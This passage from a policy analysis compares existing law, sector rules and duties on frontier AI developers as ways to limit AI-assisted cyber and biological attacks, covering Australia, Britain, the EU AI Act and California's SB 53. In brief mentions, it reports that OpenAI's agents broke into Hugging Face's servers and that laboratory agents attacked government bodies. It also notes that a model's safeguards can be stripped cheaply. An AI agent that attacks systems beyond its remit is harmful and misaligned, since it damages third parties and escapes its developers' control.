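Defenders of general law can also argue that a model's advice is less dangerous than it sounds, because lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle to an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempted attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its anthrax was a practically harmless strain used in vaccines. In the largest laboratory trial of AI's help to beginners, few participants completed the work, even though the organisers had supplied the materials.

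This is a strong argument against assuming that a chatbot makes anyone capable of a biological attack, but a weaker one for leaving the law unchanged. Aum's scientists chose the wrong strain, and a better adviser might have corrected them. Materials are an obstacle only if someone controls access to them, and most countries do not yet require companies that sell DNA to do so.

Aum turned to chemicals instead, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound months before, but making sarin was not itself an offence in Japan until parliament passed a law the month after the attack. A clear offence would have given the police a reason to enter the compound sooner. They had also been slow to act on the cult's earlier crimes, and better policing might have stopped it even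 without that offence.

For cyberattacks, access to the target is the main obstacle, since the attacker needs no controlled material. Existing law requires large operators to restrict access, and many could do it better. For a biological attack, DNA screening would close part of the gap without any duty on AI developers. Neither measure would let a government find out what a new model can do before its release. Hiring more testers would not give AISI the right to examine a model if the developer refused. If the developer then published the parameters, better enforcement could no longer stop the model from spreading.

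## Should the gap be closed sector by sector or by a law on AI developers?

Sector-specific rules would work sooner and do more against the kinds of attack seen in 2026, because they protect targets and control materials whichever model an attacker uses. Only duties on developers would let a government find out, before a new model is released, what it can do. Australian and British ministers have so far resisted such duties, partly because existing law already covers so much. British ministers have also resisted them because they fear losing access to foreign models.

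### The case for relying on existing law

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan, which left out the compulsory guardrails it had earlier proposed for high-risk AI. In Action 7, the part of the plan on keeping Australians safe, the government argues that existing legal frameworks can apply to AI as they do to other new technologies, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026). Each regulator would deal with AI in its own field, and the government would monitor the technology and respond to problems as they arose.

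The Productivity Commission similarly wanted ministers to complete a gap analysis, checking each area of law for harms that existing rules miss, and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. Companies have to pay to comply with a new law whether or not it fills a gap. If the problem lies in one statute, amending it is usually cheaper than passing another that overlaps with it, and judges already know how to interpret the existing one.

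Some experts agreed in Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), a collection of reactions to the plan. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the gap analysis and thought that building on existing law would help to avoid both gaps and overlaps. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia doubted that anyone could define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. This is a good objection to a law on AI in general but a weaker one to a law on frontier models, because such a law can identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them.

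A gap analysis is useful only if the government acts on the results. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, points out that two and a half years of consultation had already found existing law inadequate before ministers abandoned the guardrails. Bello y Villarino and Fraser also note that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in areas such as negligence and consumer law. An official could therefore study every relevant statute without learning where the gaps are.

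They also cite a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. When rules are easy to change, nobody can foresee the need for them, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Waiting is reasonable when a court can remedy the harm afterwards, such as when a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, but it is much riskier when the harm might be an epidemic.

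The plan's main new safeguard is Australia's AI Safety Institute, which tests models and advises the government. Fraser considers its budget of A$29.9 million over four years too little for everything ministers expect of the institute. It also has no power over developers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* points out that testing limits a risk only if the testers have the authority to delay or refuse a release.

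### Would a law cost Britain access to frontier models?

The British government's main argument is that a legal duty on AI developers would risk Britain losing access to their systems. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December 2026 that Britain relies on sector-based oversight and depends on the most advanced systems built in the United States (EconoTimes (2026), *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). He said that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as having all the companies and no rules (Constantin (2026), *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also rejected the idea that a country can "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

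The security argument here is serious. If a model were withheld from Britain, foreign attackers could still use it against British targets, but British hospitals and security companies could not use it to find flaws first. Britain also has little to bargain with, because it has no general-purpose developer of its own, as Smith points out. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) According to Constantin, officials also fear that creating a new regulator could cost Britain's AISI its early access to American models. A developer that shares an unfinished model with friendly scientists might be more guarded with a body that could fine it.

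GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the best available evidence on this question, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found 68 delays or non-releases in the UK or EU and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, so developers do sometimes hold models back for legal reasons. But the usual reason was data protection law, particularly on training with personal data, and the paper found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked most capable at the time, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days and only for the web version.

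The study provides limited evidence about the effects of a frontier law, because the EU could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2026, after the study ended. But it shows that access can be lost for other reasons. In June 2026 the US government barred anyone without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS. Anthropic withdrew both models as a result. GovAI's researchers think American security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

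AISI's early access is not secure either. In October Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep it, including at a gathering of developers hosted by the King. They succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But if ministers had to work that hard to keep the access when there was no law, avoiding legislation does not guarantee it.

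Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law. The American state of California has already passed one, but it is home to several leading developers, and the EU has a much larger market than Britain. His point about influence is therefore stronger than the one about legislation. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Developers' response would probably depend on those terms. A licence that took a year to obtain might well keep models out of Britain, but a duty to hand over safety documents already prepared for the EU would give developers much less reason to leave. OpenAI has supported binding UK requirements for the few organisations that make the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). It might oppose the details of a bill, but its support makes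 it harder to argue that any duty at all would drive developers away.

The government has not permanently ruled out legislation. In September a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", but Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer that copies material without permission usually risks a civil claim, not prosecution. Copyright limits on training in Britain also don't stop developers from training models in California or China.

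### The case for sector-specific rules

Supporters of sector rules would build on what existing regulators know instead of expecting a new AI regulator to learn it. An electricity regulator, for example, knows which equipment takes months to replace, and a health regulator knows how long a hospital can manage without its records. Sector regulators also have inspectors, industry contacts and, often, the power to set conditions or penalties.

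Some sector rules also control a physical bottleneck. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that Australia cannot police every model and should concentrate on the points where digital designs become physical capability. Its list includes DNA suppliers, benchtop synthesisers, automated biology laboratories, large computing facilities and operators of critical infrastructure. Synthesis screening, for example, works equally well whether the buyer got advice from a model or a textbook.

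A government can also enforce these rules at home when the developer is abroad. In August 2026, British ministers floated a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). Such a ban would be a straightforward way to keep a dangerous product out of a power station, though it would be poorly suited to improving a model's safeguards.

Research described by the University of Surrey supports putting basic defences first, since the AI-assisted campaigns documented so far exploited ordinary weaknesses. The researchers argue that a country with limited resources currently gets more protection per pound from spending on the basic security of infrastructure than from training its own advanced model. They did not compare security spending with a law on developers, which would cost a government much less than training a model.

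Basic security will not stop every attack by the strongest models. The researchers believe that AI does not yet find new ways into networks that have basic security in place, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers in July partly through a previously unknown flaw.

### Where sector rules fall short

If a new model were unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control software, the regulators for energy, water, transport and health would each need to discover this and warn the companies they supervise. None would normally have the right to examine the model, and few would have the staff to do it. Even if one regulator understood the danger, it could not make the developer correct the model for users in other sectors.

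Fragmented oversight makes the gap harder to close. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that no single Australian regulator has the technical skill, mandate and budget to manage frontier risks alone. Bello y Villarino and Fraser count at least 21 compulsory or almost compulsory federal and state policies on the use of AI within government. Separate rules for each industry could add a lot of paperwork without making anyone responsible for the model those industries share.

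Sector rules can also make operators responsible for risks they cannot control. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* explains that developers often cannot identify a model's security weaknesses until they have trained it, and that fixing them may require retraining it. A water company that uses the model can limit what it does or stop using it, but cannot retrain it. If an attacker uses a different model, the company has no relationship with that model's developer. The company must still protect its pumps, and its customers will pay for the extra security.

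Sector rules also do not control what happens inside an AI company. Breese refers to reports that agents made by American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Better security might have protected those bodies, but no duty on a health department or a water company would have required the laboratories to contain their agents.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, also objected in early 2024 that American infrastructure policy is too vague to serve as the basis for AI rules. Congress defined critical infrastructure as anything so vital that its loss would debilitate security, the economy or public health. Officials have since applied this definition to 16 sectors, which include power and water but also casinos, perfume makers and office buildings. According to official figures cited by Mercatus, three of the sectors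 make up more than half of the US economy, though such figures may count some activity twice.

Such a broad definition made sense after the attacks of September 2001, when it was mainly used for sharing information about threats and including too many companies did little harm. Mercatus expects more trouble if Congress uses it for regulation. Officials would not know which companies to deal with first, and companies would not know whether the rules applied to them. A bill meant to cover a few critical systems could regulate AI in most of the economy. Even a 2023 Senate bill known for its restraint could have covered driverless taxis, because US policy treats ride-sharing as part of the transport sector.

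This criticism applies less to Australia and the UK, whose laws mostly identify operators by the service they provide and its size. For the United States, Mercatus would prefer a short list of systems the country cannot do without. A short list would make strict duties easier to justify, but it would probably leave out small operators.

### What the EU and California require of developers

Supporters of developer duties argue that only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it and fix a weakness for every user at once. Voluntary testing has been uneven. According to CSIS, a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Some developers also want firmer rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's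 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and permission for rival companies to co-ordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of the law he wanted already existed in Europe.

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) both place binding duties on AI developers. SB 53 was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Under both laws, whether a model is covered depends on the total number of calculations used to train it. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in California.

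| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or designated by the European Commission | Above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with more duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model before release |
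| Outside testing | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
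| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks and letting the Commission examine a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Act describes developers' duties only broadly, and the details are in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The code lets a developer skip outside testing if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator.

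California relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must issue a report before deploying a new model, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. These summaries matter because a company may use a dangerous model for months without releasing it.

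SB 53 is better suited to biological attacks than to most cyberattacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a person directs an AI agent against a hospital and supervises its work, the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The EU's code, by contrast, also covers models that make it easier for people to carry out serious cyberattacks.

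ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Lawmakers considered requiring outside evaluation in California's bill and in a similar New York bill, but removed the requirement from both. Illinois has since approved a law that requires it, according to CSIS.

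A more favourable view is that the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but the public may come to harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose enough for officials to check them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly values a steady supply of reports over a single check before release. But *Trust but Verify* accepts that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information on serious incidents. The law's definitions were too narrow to cover even the Hugging Face break-in.

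### Can other countries rely on these laws?

Developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so a safeguard added for the EU may also protect people in Britain or Australia. Officials in any country can read the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish. Other governments get these benefits with almost no effort or expense, which is a fair argument for not rushing to copy the laws.

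The size of the benefits is uncertain. CSIS doubts that similar rules in different places show a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. Many of the same researchers, companies and campaigners helped to write the European and American rules, and industry practice was developing at the same time. A developer might therefore have adopted a particular safeguard without either law.

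Other countries also have no right to the most useful information, the incident reports that developers send to authorities in the EU or California. California keeps these reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. An electricity company in New Zealand might be using a model involved in an incident and not be told. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, the developer could still sell it in Australia. The American rules could also be overturned, because the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and wants Congress to override those it considers burdensome.

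### Open-weight models under the two laws

Neither law bans open-weight models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers of open-source models that do pose this risk must assess and reduce it, just as developers of closed models must. The Commission could order such a model's withdrawal, but could not recall copies already downloaded.

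People who alter a model are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, so the Act would probably not apply to the person who did it, although existing criminal law might, depending on what they intended.

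California's thresholds miss many open-weight models. CSIS found only three models above the Californian threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and about fifteen between the European and Californian thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. Even so, a cheap and capable model such as DeepSeek-R1 can fall below the threshold. Attackers used cheap open-weight models in autumn 2026, so a law like SB 53 might have covered the world's strongest models but not the ones used in the attacks.

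Lower thresholds would cover more of these models, but also more small companies and researchers. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, even if training it took little computing power. California has no equivalent power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to approve the change.

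Developers might also become more careful without being ordered to. CEPS (2026), a European research institute, describes a scenario in which open-source developers gradually start releasing models more responsibly to protect their reputations and their access to the European market. This could happen with developers who need European customers, but a developer that publishes a model free of charge and sells nothing in Europe has less to lose.

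### How the three approaches compare

The table compares existing law on its own with the changes each of the other approaches would bring.

| | Existing law alone | Stronger sector rules | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Punishes attackers whom police can identify and reach | Make targets harder to enter, if small operators are covered | Could reduce help from the strongest models, but not from copies already published |
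| Biological attacks | Allows early arrest if police learn of the plot | Screening can stop a purchase whatever model gave the advice | Testing could reveal dangerous abilities before release |
| Infrastructure attacks | Larger operators already have security duties | Could extend good backups and manual controls to more operators | Could correct a weakness in a model that many operators share |
| Speed | Available now | Months if a power exists, longer for a new statute | Probably years, mainly for future models |
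| Reach over foreign firms | Weak if they have no staff or assets in the country | Indirect, through local buyers and importers | Direct in law, but dependent on the firm's need for the market |
| Cost | Low for companies, but victims bear more losses | Spread among many operators and their customers | Concentrated on a few large developers, with some risk of delayed releases |

Nobody appears to have calculated the costs of all three on the same basis. Only a few companies would have to pay to comply with a duty on developers, but the whole economy could bear the cost of losing a frontier model. Thousands of organisations would have to pay to comply with sector rules, but the better backups they paid for would also protect them against fires, floods and ordinary mistakes.

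### Combining them

The approaches mostly bind different people, so a country can use more than one. It could begin with measures that need no new statute, such as enforcing security duties, helping small operators and adding screening conditions to import permits. It could then pass a wider screening law and strengthen the duties on shared suppliers. A government that opposed an AI law could still take all these steps, and they would give foreign developers little reason to withhold a model.

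A law on developers could then be narrow, covering only the most capable models. It could require developers to test whether these models could help someone carry out a serious attack, to share the results and to report dangerous incidents. Business Quarter notes that any new law would have to decide whether duties belong with developers, with the organisations that use their models, or both. A sensible law would make each responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for the model's abilities and safeguards, and a water company using the model would answer for its passwords, its backups and what it allowed the model to do.

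Sector regulators and the body overseeing AI developers would have to share information. If AISI's tests showed that a model could find flaws in pump controllers, water companies would need a warning before the model's release, with enough detail to protect themselves but not enough to help an attacker. One technical body in each country could test models for every sector, so that each regulator did not have to hire its own specialists. AISI and its Australian counterpart are the obvious candidates, but the Australian institute would need more money and both would need a legal right to the information.

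Governments could limit the extra work for developers by accepting documents already prepared for other governments. SB 53 takes a similar approach within the United States by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. A British or Australian law could require a copy of a developer's EU risk assessment or Californian incident report, and ask for more only when the local danger was different. This would not help with a developer that complied with neither the EU nor the Californian law, and Britain or Australia would depend partly on foreign definitions of a serious incident.

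Sharing information with other countries could also help. Telecompaper reports that British ministers have proposed limiting the information shared abroad under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Australia. Britain could therefore still warn the countries most likely to be using the same models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to begin work on a global code for AI. If Reynolds is right that one country has too little influence, such a code deserves more effort, though a voluntary one would give officials no new powers.

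Australia's planned digital duty of care is another possible route. It could require online services to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and Fraser thinks it could apply to AI providers without being limited to AI. That would make it a general law that covers developers, but it would help with biological or cyber attacks only if Parliament included those harms in the duty. The government first promised the duty in late 2024 and was still working on the legislation in 2026.

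The power to stop a release would be the hardest to agree on. The Commission can restrict a model in the EU, while SB 53 gives California no such general power. A country could begin with duties to test and report, which are less likely to drive developers away. But if the tests showed that an open-weight model would give substantial help to a biological attacker, officials could only ask the developer not to publish it.
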